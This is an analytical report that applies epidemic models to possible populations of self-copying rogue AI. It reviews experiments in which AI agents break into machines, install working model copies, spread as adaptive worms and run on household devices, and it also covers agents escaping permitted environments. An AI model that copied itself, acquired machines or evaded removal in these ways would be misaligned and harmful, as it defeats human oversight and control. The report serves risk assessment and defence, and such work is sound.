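# Epidemic control as a model for responding to self-copying rogue AI

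## What is a rogue AI population, and why compare it to an epidemic?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts outside the control of anyone authorised to run it. A rogue AI population is a group of these systems that run at the same time on different machines and can set up more systems like themselves. Nobody has yet documented a self-sustaining one. People worry about the possibility because AI systems can already do these things separately: break into computers, rent servers, install software, and work together in large groups.

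The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely this is, according to the report. The spread of a rogue AI population matters mostly because it makes control harder to regain. Someone can stop a single runaway program by switching off its server, but if a thousand are running and new ones start as fast as people remove the old ones, switching off servers may never eliminate them all.

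Epidemiologists have studied similar problems for more than a century. They have a theory of when something that reproduces itself dies out, stays small or becomes permanently established, and many disease-control campaigns have tested it. How much of this work applies to rogue AI depends first on what exactly is spreading.

### A file is not yet a copy

A modern AI system is built around a model, a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. The model's abilities are encoded in its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training and stored as a file. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from March 2026, puts the size of a model with 500 billion weights at roughly a terabyte. Running a model that large requires loading all the weights into the memory of specialised chips, which takes an expensive server. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download,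 run and alter these "open-weight" models. Others keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so customers send text to the company's machines and get text back.

A model on its own only gives answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses the term "AI agent" for a system that can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating work to other agents, with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is a model plus an ordinary program that runs it in a loop. The program gives the model its instructions and notes, the model outputs an action to take, and the program carries out that action and feeds the result back to the model for the next round.

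A stolen weights file on a hard disk does nothing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts self-replication as complete only when an agent, without human supervision, has deployed a working replica on other machines, consisting of the weights, the application code and the software environment they need. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, use a stricter test. Their unit of population is an active system with a model, memory, tools and computing power, and it counts as a new member only if it can help add further members. Suppose an agent copies its weights to ten servers and gets the model running on three, but only one of those three has the tools and money to do the same again. By their rule, the population has grown by one. A controlling program and its helpers also count as one member if they act as a single system.

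This strict way of counting is the right one for measuring spread. A count of stolen files would exaggerate the danger on the first day. It would also hide a later danger, because a file that nobody is running can still start a new outbreak.

### Three things that can spread

In the case that has drawn the most attention, an agent obtains computing power, loads a weights file onto it (its own or an open-weight model's) and starts a new copy. Models have done this in laboratory set-ups. The main obstacle is size, since a terabyte of weights takes time to move and few machines can run a model that large. Once running, the copy doesn't depend on any AI company, so nobody can cut it off by closing an account for model access.

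Other agents have much less to copy. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents built on OpenClaw, a free program that became very popular in early 2026. Each OpenClaw agent differs from the others in a handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, which hold its instructions and memory. It does its thinking with a model rented from a provider. To reproduce, the agent needs only to copy the text files to another server, which takes about a second, and start the free program there. The essay rates this as a smaller threat than escaped weights, closer to computer viruses than to a takeover, but predicts that it will arrive sooner because it demands much less skill. A provider that recognises such an agent can refuse to serve it, but the agent may then switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.

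In the remaining case, unsafe behaviour spreads between agents that are already running, and no new agent starts. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen. One agent finds a forbidden shortcut, such as fetching the answers to a test from a restricted server. Another agent reads about the shortcut in a shared file or message, takes it for established work and follows it, then leaves its own notes for others. This changes the text each agent reads when deciding what to do next, but not its weights. Ordinary documents can also spread unsafe behaviour. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies hostile instructions that move between personal assistants with no direct link, only through the reports and notes their owners exchange.

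The parts that an epidemic needs look different in each case.

| | Model with its weights | Agent files and a rented model | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | A server with enough specialised chips | A small server, plus an account with a model provider | An agent that is already running |
| Transmission | A new working copy starts on another machine | The files reach another server and a new agent starts there | Another agent reads the material and acts on it |
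| Recovery | Shutdown, wiping, or loss of money or access | The same, or a provider's refusal to serve | Self-correction, reset or quarantine |
| Immunity | Repaired software flaws, changed passwords, stricter checks on customers | Filters at model providers and hosting companies | Training that makes agents resist; closed channels between them |

These categories can overlap, and an agent can move from one to another. Crawley and Tanaka count an existing agent as a new member of the population if other members recruit it and it then helps to add more, so a population can grow through contagious behaviour as well as copying. An agent that starts with a rented model may later move to one it can run itself.

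The comparison with disease fits worst on immunity. Most people who survive measles never catch it again, but a server that is wiped and restarted with the same flaw is as vulnerable as before. In the model of Wu and colleagues, an agent that has recovered can immediately become susceptible again. Gonorrhoea is a closer comparison, because a person can catch it any number of times. A rogue AI outbreak would therefore not end through machines becoming immune after infection. People would have to repair the flaw or close the channel. They have an advantage over doctors, because a software company can send the same repair to millions of machines in a day.

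### Reproduction number, generation time, herd immunity

The reproduction number, written R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes before it ends. For rogue AI, it is the average number of new copies that one copy sets up before somebody removes it or it fails. If R is two, one copy leads to two, those two lead to four, and the tenth round adds 1,024 copies. Suppose defenders then get faster at finding copies, so that half of the copies set up one new copy each and the other half set up none. R is now one half. A thousand copies lead to 500, those lead to 250, and after about ten rounds the last one is gone. The population dies out even though some copies still replicate, because the average is below one.

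Published values of R are not always comparable, because papers may count infections over different stretches of time. *AgentWorm* (2026), a paper on attacks that pass from agent to agent, uses two. For the most compliant model, it multiplies five contacts by a success rate of 0.84 to get an R of 4.2, which is the number of new infections in a single cycle of activity. Elsewhere it counts over the whole time an agent stays infected, assuming that operators clean up 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, and gets an R between 21 and 32 for the models it tested. Only the larger figures match the definition above. The paper also goes too far in stating that any R above one guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak. R is an average, so even when it is above one, somebody may find the first case before it spreads. Wu and colleagues say only that an R above one creates some chance of a large cascade.

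Calculating how fast an infection spreads requires the generation time as well as R, because R does not measure time. The generation time is the average interval between the start of one infection and the start of the infections it causes. With an R of two, the ten rounds above take ten days if the generation time is a day. If it is a month, they take ten months, and defenders have that long to notice and respond.

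A population has herd immunity when enough of its members are immune that an infection cannot keep spreading, even though some remain unprotected. Suppose each case infects four others when everyone is susceptible (R = 4). If three quarters of the population becomes immune, three of those four infections fail, and each case causes only one more. If slightly more than three quarters is immune, the outbreak shrinks. In general, the immune share must exceed 1 − 1/R. Defenders will never repair every computer in the world, but by this rule they don't need to. However, the rule assumes that contacts are roughly random, and an agent that can scan for unrepaired machines breaks that assumption.

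### From control to extinction

Campaigns against disease have often gone wrong over what they were trying to achieve. In March 1997, the Dahlem Workshop on eradication set out a series of increasingly ambitious goals, which Dowdle defines in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*.

Control is the lowest rung. It means reducing a disease, through deliberate and continuing effort, to a level that people in the area accept, as with diarrhoeal disease. Elimination means zero cases in a defined area, again with continuing effort. The workshop distinguished two kinds. Elimination of a disease can leave the microbe in place, as with neonatal tetanus, whose bacterium lives in soil. Elimination of infection means that the microbe no longer infects anyone in the area, and the examples are measles and poliomyelitis. Eradication means that infections have fallen to zero worldwide and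 permanently, as with smallpox, so control measures can stop. Extinction is the top rung and means that the microbe no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. The workshop had no example of extinction, and even the smallpox virus survives in laboratory freezers.

A disease that stays in a place indefinitely, without fresh arrivals from outside, is endemic there. Malaria is endemic in much of tropical Africa.

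These levels apply fairly directly to rogue AI. Control would mean a small number of rogue copies that someone always has to keep hunting. Elimination would mean no copies running in one country's networks or one company's data centres, with preventive measures still in place. Eradication would mean no copies running anywhere and no further need for those measures. Extinction in Dowdle's sense would require deleting every stored weights file that could restart an outbreak, which is hard to imagine for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. People who study populations use the word more loosely, to mean that no living members remain. In that sense, a rogue AI population can be extinct while its weights are still stored on disks. This looser sense is the one that matters in practice, provided someone monitors the stored weights.

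Dowdle also lists three conditions that make a disease eradicable: a measure can interrupt transmission, a practical test can find infections able to spread, and the microbe cannot live and multiply outside people. Smallpox met all three, but it is far from obvious that rogue AI would meet any of them.

### From computer viruses to AI agents

The comparison between programs and germs is older than the AI systems that have revived it. The word "virus" was probably used for harmful programs before the 1980s (Kopriva, 2024, *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*), but the American computer scientist Fred Cohen gave the first careful treatment. His *Computer Viruses* (1987), a version of a 1984 paper, defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly a changed one. To convey the danger, he described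 a disease that infects every animal it reaches, shows no symptoms and kills all its victims at the same preset moment. If even a week passed between the disease's arrival and that moment, he thought, only a few remote villages would survive.

Cohen extended the biological analogy to treatment, writing in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) that a cure depends on detection. He proved that perfect detection is impossible. Suppose a procedure could correctly decide, for any program, whether it is a virus. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on itself and infects other programs only if the verdict is "not a virus", so either verdict would be wrong. Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, with no sharing between users, but he admitted that people who wanted to benefit from each other's work would not accept it.

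Proofs of this kind rule out a perfect detector, but counts of real infections showed that a good one may be enough. A group at IBM followed several hundred thousand office computers for six years. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) reported in *Computer Viruses* that fewer than a tenth of the thousands of known viruses for DOS, then the common operating system for personal computers, had ever turned up in a real incident. Ten viruses caused more than two thirds of all incidents in the final year. They used epidemiology to explain this. Each virus has a birth rate, at which infected machines infect others, and a death rate, at which people find and clean infected machines. If the death rate is higher, the virus may reach a few machines but then disappears. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an earlier IBM paper, had already concluded that many viruses had a birth rate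 lower than their death rate.

In early 1992, news reports warned that a virus called Michelangelo would wipe hundreds of thousands of computers on 6 March, and later reports raised the number to millions. IBM's counts showed that the virus was not common, and White and colleagues estimated that about as many hard disks would fail that day from ordinary faults. Brain, one of the first DOS viruses, spread when people started their computers from infected diskettes. It faded after manufacturers began to build in hard disks, because people then rarely started a machine from a diskette, but nobody had planned this as a defence. White and colleagues found that, worldwide, changes in the machines people used had mattered more to the rise and fall of viruses than anti-virus software, though the software worked well inside organisations that used it properly.

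In 2026, researchers again used this vocabulary, this time for AI agents. *AgentWorm* calculated how many agents would stay infected in the long run and called the result an endemic equilibrium. Wu and colleagues adopted the standard division of a population into susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Crawley and Tanaka drew on ecology instead because agents, unlike most germs, can work together. A large group may therefore succeed at break-ins that a small one could not, so a population that would shrink with ten members might grow with a thousand.

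These papers rest on thinner evidence than the IBM record. *AgentWorm* projected its equilibrium from success rates in an experiment. Wu and colleagues measured one step in a longer process, whether an agent would continue unsafe work that the experimenters had handed to it, and they say that they did not observe an outbreak. Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and offer it as a prediction made before the event. The IBM group measured birth and death rates for viruses outside the laboratory, but nobody has yet done so for rogue AI.

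A rogue AI population that got started could go extinct, as most computer viruses did. It could stay small or confined to a few networks for as long as people kept working to contain it. Or it could become permanent, as malaria is where mosquitoes and poverty sustain it. The epidemic comparison raises the question of which conditions lead to each outcome, and which of those conditions people can still change.

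## How close are AI systems to sustaining a spreading population?

Nobody has measured a birth rate for rogue AI outside the laboratory, but since 2025 several research groups have measured parts of one inside it. The tests became harder as the models improved. In the earliest tests, a model only had to copy itself to a machine it could already use. By October 2026, researchers were asking whether a model could spread across cheap television boxes.

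### Copying without breaking in

In 2025 a team at Fudan University tested 32 AI agents, and 11 of them made working copies of themselves. A copy counted only if it worked like the original, was separate from it and kept running. Copying files, starting a program, reading the error messages and trying again is roughly routine system administration, and the agents didn't have to break into anything to do it.

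Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 86 component tasks in 20 groups that test four abilities: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights out of where they are stored, setting up a copy on other machines, and keeping it running there long term. They tested five leading models in 2025 and concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten tries at each task, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the 20 groups.

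RepliBench scored each task separately, which overstates a model's ability to do the whole job. A model that passes each of four stages 80 per cent of the time gets through all four in a row only 41 per cent of the time. Finding out whether models could do the whole job required running the stages in sequence.

### Breaking in, then copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., May 2026) reports more than a thousand trials by Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In most trials, the researchers told an agent on one machine to break into a second and install a working model and agent there. A trial succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

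The researchers made the task easier in several ways. They planted one simple flaw in each target, left out the defences a real company would have, and gave the agent the target's address. Each target had chips powerful enough to run the model, and its web application held login details for the whole machine, which real applications rarely do.

| Model | What it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all trials |
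|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Another model | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | Another model | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | Another model | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Another model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | Another model | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | Another model | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0% | 0% |
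| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The 81 per cent success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how often it installed a different model. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, as OpenAI does with GPT, so these models could not copy themselves and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore start an outbreak very effectively, but the next generation would consist of Qwen copies, which have a success rate of 19 per cent.

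The paper's main figures exclude trials in which the model refused. A copy that refuses to attack produces no offspring, so the last column better indicates how these models would spread in the form their developers released. Someone who wanted an outbreak could retrain an open-weight model not to refuse, as Air and colleagues point out, and the higher main figures would then apply.

Most of the recent progress came in installing the model, since the targets were easy to break into. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its trials but produced only two working installations. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 29 in the same number of trials. The newest closed model in the test dates from March 2026, so these rates probably understate what the models available now can do.

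For an epidemic to continue, the copies must also make further copies. When the team used an installed copy of Qwen3.5-122B to attack the next target, 9 per cent of trials succeeded, and 6 per cent did in the following round, again excluding refusals. The researchers' software restarted the agent between most of these rounds. In a variant where the agent had to launch the next generation itself, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 trials and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

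In the most impressive result, researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a rented machine and then left it alone. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread to three more rented machines, exploiting a different flaw on each, before the researchers stopped it. The four machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Crawley and Tanaka's strict rule counts a new member only if it can help add others. By that rule, the population had grown from one to at least three and probably four.

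### The Toronto worm

A worm is malicious software that spreads through a network without anyone opening a file or starting a program. Older worms use a fixed method of entry. WannaCry, which disrupted organisations in 150 countries in 2017, relied on one flaw, so repairing that flaw protected a machine from it. In June 2026 a group led from the University of Toronto described a worm that contains a language model and works out a separate approach for each machine it reaches, so a single repair doesn't stop this kind of worm.

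In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues released their prototype worm on an isolated virtual network of servers, office computers and smaller connected devices. The worm reached half of the network in about five days. It used an open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip, but the team has not published the model's name.

The Toronto worm also got its computing power from the machines it captured. Palisade's method requires a powerful chip in every target. In Toronto, captured machines with such chips ran the model for those without them, so even a simple device could help the worm spread. The attacker paid nothing for each new infection. Because the worm ran its own model, no AI company could cut off its access.

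This division of labour makes the infection count a poor measure of the population. A captured camera controlled by a captured server is a helper, and under Crawley and Tanaka's rule the two count as one member. Half of the network was infected, but there must have been fewer independent copies than infected machines.

Guan and colleagues call their network a worst case because it had no internal barriers between groups of machines. They expect that even basic barriers would limit the worm substantially. The worm exploited only weaknesses that defenders could have known about, such as published flaws that nobody had fixed. However, the team deliberately gave it no means of hiding and did not use the strongest models available.

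Five days is slow for a worm, because the Toronto prototype had to query its model hundreds of times per target to examine the machine and plan an approach. Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each, but they had the address of a machine with one easily exploited flaw. The Toronto figure is probably the better guide to how fast an AI worm would move through an office network in mid-2026, since that worm had to find its own route.

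### Fifteen television boxes

Few computers on the internet have chips that can run a capable model, but cheap household devices are much more numerous. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models may be months away from being able to replicate on devices such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. They based this on three separate experiments, none of which showed the whole process on real devices.

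In one experiment, a small model with 9 billion weights got a model running on 8 of the 9 types of unfamiliar hardware tested. Ordinary malware cannot work out how to run on a device that its programmer did not plan for.

Another experiment tested whether cheap devices have enough computing power to run an AI model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the team bought 15 TV boxes for about $55 each and split Google's Gemma 4, with 26 billion weights, across them. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they could run it. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). A token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. At that rate, the boxes would take about 43 minutes to write a thousand tokens.

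In the remaining experiment, which tested spread, the team set up eight cloud machines to imitate Android devices, put a worm on one, and tasked it with installing a working model on the others. Among the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but failed to combine them.

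This experiment also gave the model the most help. Anyone could connect to the imitation devices without a login, so Zhou and Freeman say that a worm would do no better than this against real ones. The devices were also too small for the model in charge of the copying, so the team ran it on another server.

The only model that could manage the spread was too large to fit on the devices. Anthropic expects small models to close this gap soon. By the researchers' rough estimate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. The researchers also found that small models did better when earlier copies left notes for later ones. Success at the setup task rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later generations.

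Even then, such a population would grow slowly. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days, though no experiment has measured this. Their forecast is plausible because the devices run the model slowly. If a copy needs 300 queries to take over its next target, and the model writes 200 tokens for each, the writing alone takes about 43 hours at 0.39 tokens a second.

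A population of AI copies running on smart devices would have little computing power for its size, though it could still be very hard to get rid of. A criminal network called Kimwolf once infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand TV boxes. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, reports that a network this large would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If every copy needed 15 boxes, two million boxes could hold about 130,000 copies, but together they would have no more computing power than five standard AI servers.

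### How realistic are the tests?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, sharply criticized the Anthropic post, writing that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had still failed to show what the headline claimed. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs had orders to spread, and that the target machines required no password. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at The Register, a technology news site, raised similar objections. Dan Lahav, who runs the security company Irregular, had argued more generally about the Toronto worm that what works in a laboratory usually falls well short of serious damage in the world, in The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026).

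Kurtzer is right that Anthropic did not demonstrate a complete replicator. The directing model ran on a separate server, so the eight machines in the network look more like one copy with helpers than eight copies. But his criticism doesn't apply to the Palisade trials on rented machines, where each new copy ran its own model and attacked the next target itself.

His point about orders matters less than it seems to, because an outbreak could start with a person giving a model the same orders that the researchers gave. People have written and released worms for decades. His point would be decisive if the question were whether an AI system would start to spread on its own initiative, and the evidence on that is mixed. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their work came under pressure, but they also report that AISI has seen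 no spontaneous attempts, even as scores on its replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

The sceptics also doubt, on practical grounds, that the tests are a good guide to the real world, because the targets were poorly defended, the model files are enormous, and the models need expensive chips. The strength of each objection depends on which machines the copies are spreading across.

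Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and runs on two H100 chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips, are reachable from the internet and have a flaw the model can exploit, though they did not test this. Owners of these expensive servers also have good reason to protect them and watch for unauthorized use.

A useful model can run on TV boxes worth $825 in total, which weakens the objection about chips. The boxes also weaken the objection about soft targets. Kimwolf reached two million devices without AI, so many boxes are poorly protected, although real ones will often be harder to enter than Anthropic's imitations.

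The objection about large files holds up better. A model that moved between household devices would send a lot of data between machines that normally never communicate. Stanciuc reports from Anthropic's analysis that internet providers could notice this and cut off the affected customers. However, a copy does not always have to send its weights to the next machine. In some of the Palisade trials, the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public library of models, without being prompted to. Such a download looks like ordinary traffic on a company's AI server but would look odd on a television box.

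The harm a worm could do is separate from how long it would last. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published in 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examines how AI might help people build worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world in 2017. Such worms can do most of their damage within days. A persistent population, however, might do very little. AISI says a replicating agent's effects could range from those of an especially bad spam bot to costly cyberattacks. GovAI also observes that few published models connect test scores to harm, and this is true of replication scores too.

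### From one copying step to a lasting population

All these tests measured whether a model can do some or all of the work of making a copy. For a population to last, the copies must repeatedly make new copies, survive people's efforts to remove them, and keep paying for or stealing the machines they run on.

The measured success rates are already high enough for growth if a copy makes enough attempts. The reproduction number is the success rate multiplied by the number of attempts a copy makes in its lifetime. At the 33 per cent that Qwen3.6-27B achieved, a copy needs about three attempts on suitable machines to replace itself, and at 6 per cent it needs about 17. A program that runs day and night could easily make that many, so even a model with a low success rate could sustain an outbreak where targets were plentiful. Nobody knows how many suitable targets a copy would find outside these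 experiments, because the researchers gave the Palisade agents their targets and the Toronto worm ran on a network that its makers had filled with vulnerable machines.

Much less is known about how long copies survive. None of the tests reports a removal rate, the share of copies lost each day. The Toronto worm left consistent traces that monitoring software could look for, but nobody has published a trial of defenders using them against it. Air and colleagues argue that copies could appear faster than people can remove them, since each copy takes under an hour to make and companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion. That median covers intrusions in general, though, and an agent that scans for targets and moves 119 gigabytes at a time is more conspicuous than most intruders.

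A copy running on household devices could fail even if nobody was looking for it. If a model is split across 15 devices and one goes offline, the model stops unless the copy can move that device's work elsewhere. Suppose each device has a 2 per cent chance of being unplugged or losing its connection on a given day. The copy then has about a one in four chance of losing at least one device each day. A copy that needs several days to set up a successor would have to become good at repairing itself before it could produce one. Anthropic's trials did not test this.

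Copies would also need money for computing. A single A100 chip, enough to run Qwen3.6-27B, rents for $1 to $2 an hour according to Air and colleagues, so each copy would need $24 to $48 a day. A thousand copies would need up to $48,000 a day, which they would have to earn or steal through accounts that payment companies and cloud providers can close. RepliBench includes tasks about obtaining resources, but no published test has shown an AI system supporting a growing number of copies with its own income.

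A rogue AI that used stolen machines would not have to rent any, and the Toronto worm ran on captured computers for a week. But the researchers had put machines with suitable chips on the network for it to capture. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic's experiments also did not show replication through commercial data centres, where most of the powerful chips are. Until a model can spread through data centres, or a much smaller one can manage the whole process on household devices, a rogue population would have to run on the few powerful machines that their owners have left unprotected.

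## What decides whether the population grows or dies out?

A population of rogue AI copies grows if it gains members faster than it loses them. The birth rate is the number of new copies each copy sets up per day, and the death rate is the fraction of copies that disappear per day because somebody finds them, their money runs out or their machine fails. Mathematicians call a model built from these two rates a birth-and-death process. It gives a rough estimate of how fast defenders would have to act, and it explains why the last few copies take so long to remove.

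### Copying against removal

If each copy sets up b new copies per day (the copying rate) and a constant fraction m of the copies disappears each day (the removal rate), a copy survives 1/m days on average. The reproduction number R is the copying rate multiplied by the average lifetime, or b/m, as in *Stochastic epidemic models* (2009). The population changes by a fraction b − m per day, so it grows if b is larger than m, or equivalently if R is above one.

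Nobody has measured either rate for rogue AI, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose the population doubles every 5 days, roughly the pace that Anthropic's researchers expected on household devices, and that a copy survives for 30 days on average. Doubling in 5 days requires net growth of about 0.14 per day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 5). The removal rate is 1/30, or about 0.03, per day. The copying rate, b, is the sum of the two, about 0.17 per day, which means each copy makes a new one about every six days. Over 30 days, a copy sets up about five others, so R is about 5.

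To stop the growth, defenders have to remove the average copy before it replaces itself. In this example, they can cut mean survival from 30 days to below about 6, or leave survival unchanged and block slightly more than four fifths of all copying. The effects of the two approaches multiply, so if software repairs halve the copying rate, a mean survival of just under 12 days is enough.

Two outbreaks with the same doubling time would look identical on a graph of infected machines, but one can be much harder to stop. If a second population also doubles every 5 days but its copies survive for only 2 days on average, each copy must make about 0.64 new copies per day, which gives an R of only 1.3. Defenders need to speed up removal by a little under a third to stop this population from growing, compared with fivefold for the first.

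Neither population could double forever, because suitable machines would run out. *Extinction times in the subcritical stochastic SIS logistic epidemic* (Brightwell, House and Luczak, 2013) studies a version of the model with a fixed number of hosts, in which a cleaned host can be infected again at once. If R is above one, the infected share of hosts climbs to about 1 − 1/R and stays near that level for a very long time. With an R of 5 and 1,000 suitable servers, about 800 would be running copies at that level.

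### Luck matters most at the start

An R of 5 does not guarantee an outbreak, because somebody may shut down the first copy on its first day. The chance of this can be worked out by asking what happens first to a single copy. It is removed with probability m/(b + m), and then the population is extinct. Otherwise it makes a second copy, and then both copies and all their descendants have to die out. If q is the chance that one copy's descendants eventually die out, then

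q = m/(b + m) + (b/(b + m)) × q²

When b is larger than m, the relevant solution is q = m/b, or 1/R. A population that starts with n independent copies dies out only if every copy's line dies out, so the chance of extinction is (m/b)ⁿ. *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* gives the same result for an infection in its early stages. When R is one or less, the population is certain to die out eventually.

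In the example with 30-day survival, there is a 19 per cent chance that a single escaped copy and all its descendants die out. Most of that comes from the 16 per cent chance that the copy disappears before it has copied itself. For ten copies, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in 13 million. If defenders cut mean survival to 7 days, which is not quite enough to stop growth, the chance of dying out rises to 83 per cent for a single copy's line and 16 per cent for all ten lines. Faster removal is therefore useful even when it leaves R slightly above one, because most single escapes would die out.

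These figures depend on two assumptions that may be wrong for rogue AI. The first is that a one-day-old copy is as likely to be removed as a month-old one. If every copy survived for exactly 30 days, the chance that a single copy and its descendants die out would drop from 19 per cent to less than 1 per cent. The second is that copies are removed independently. Ten copies running on one stolen cloud account could vanish together when the provider closes it, in which case their chance of extinction is closer to the 19 per cent for a single copy than to one in 13 million.

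### The last hundred copies

Suppose defenders find an outbreak only after it reaches 10,000 copies, then cut mean survival to 4 days. R is now about 0.7, and the population halves roughly every nine days. The formula that Brightwell and colleagues derived for a shrinking epidemic puts the average time to extinction at about 110 days. The population takes 59 days to fall to 100 copies and about 51 more to die out.

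| Mean survival | R | Average time until 10,000 copies are gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 0.34 | 29 days |
| 4 days | 0.69 | 110 days |
| 5.5 days | 0.95 | about 700 days |

The bottom row shows that if defenders get R only just below one, the population shrinks so slowly that they would have to keep up the effort for almost two years.

The end date is also hard to predict. With 4-day survival, the last copy would disappear between day 89 and day 141 nine times out of ten. When few cases remain, their number drifts up and down at random instead of declining smoothly. Brightwell and colleagues compared the final stages of Ebola in Sierra Leone, of smallpox and of polio with smooth curves of decline, and the curves fitted poorly near the end in all three.

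After 59 days, only about 100 of the 10,000 copies remain, and a government or company might well decide that the emergency is over and stop too soon. If mean survival then goes back to 30 days, the population returns to 10,000 in about 33 days. *Modelling the Stochastic Importation Dynamics and Establishment of Novel Pathogenic Strains* (2024) shows how to calculate, for a disease, the chance that an outbreak has ended by a given date after an intervention begins. Defenders could use the same calculation to decide in advance how long to continue their response, instead of judging by how little activity they see.

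### One escape a day

The model so far assumes that no copies arrive from outside. Suppose instead that one arrives each day, because an agent escapes from a company's servers or somebody deliberately releases one, while defenders keep mean survival at 4 days. Each arrival leads to about 3.2 copies in total, including itself, before its line dies out. Each copy lasts 4 days on average, so about 13 are running at any time, indefinitely. The network would have no copies running on roughly one day in 900.

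With one escape a week, the average falls to about two copies, and the network is empty more than a third of the time, so someone who checked on an empty day could wrongly conclude that the outbreak was over. Better removal makes this standing population smaller, but only ending the escapes can bring it to zero for good.

In *Evolutionary AI Control*, the independent researcher Cadotte (2026) considers what happens if the source of unauthorised copies is itself growing. He imagines a coding agent that is allowed to copy itself to work on large tasks in parallel. A few of its copies start others outside the permitted environment. Monitoring removes these fast enough that each leaves fewer than one successor on average, so every unauthorised line dies out. The total number of unauthorised copies can still rise without limit, because the authorised population keeps growing and supplying new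 ones.

As an invented example, suppose that in each generation the authorised population grows by 10 per cent, one new unauthorised copy appears for every 1,000 authorised agents, and each existing unauthorised copy leaves half a successor on average. The unauthorised population then settles at one for every 600 authorised agents. A company with 600 agents would have one rogue copy at a time, and a company with six million would have 10,000, even if its monitoring worked equally well.

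This is the most realistic of Cadotte's four counterexamples, which all concern populations that seem safe when each part is checked separately. Companies do run growing numbers of agents, and the argument doesn't require the agents to be clever. The counterexample also means that the escape rate per agent is not enough to judge safety, because the number of escapes per day matters and rises with deployment.

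### When copies work together

In the basic model, R is the same for ten copies as for ten thousand. That would be wrong if copies helped each other. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. Ecologists now use the term Allee effect for any case where individuals do better when there are more of them. In a strong Allee effect, a population shrinks unless it is above some critical size.

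Crawley and Tanaka apply this to AI agents. In their model, all N copies work together on one attempt to gain more computing power, for example by searching for a way into a large system. They divide up the possibilities and share what they find. If the attempt succeeds, every copy can use the opening, so the number of new copies is proportional to N. The population loses a constant fraction of its copies in each round, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

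The population grows if the chance of success is above a break-even level, which is the fraction lost per round divided by the number of new copies per existing copy after a success. If a success adds one new copy for each existing one and a fifth of the population is lost each round, break-even is 20 per cent.

More copies can search more possibilities, but each doubling of the search effort helps only a little, because the easy routes have already been tried. Crawley and Tanaka describe this with a number they call the collaboration gain, written β. Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2 to the power of −β. The critical population size follows:

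critical size = tested size × [(1 − success at tested size) / (1 − break-even success)]^(1/β)

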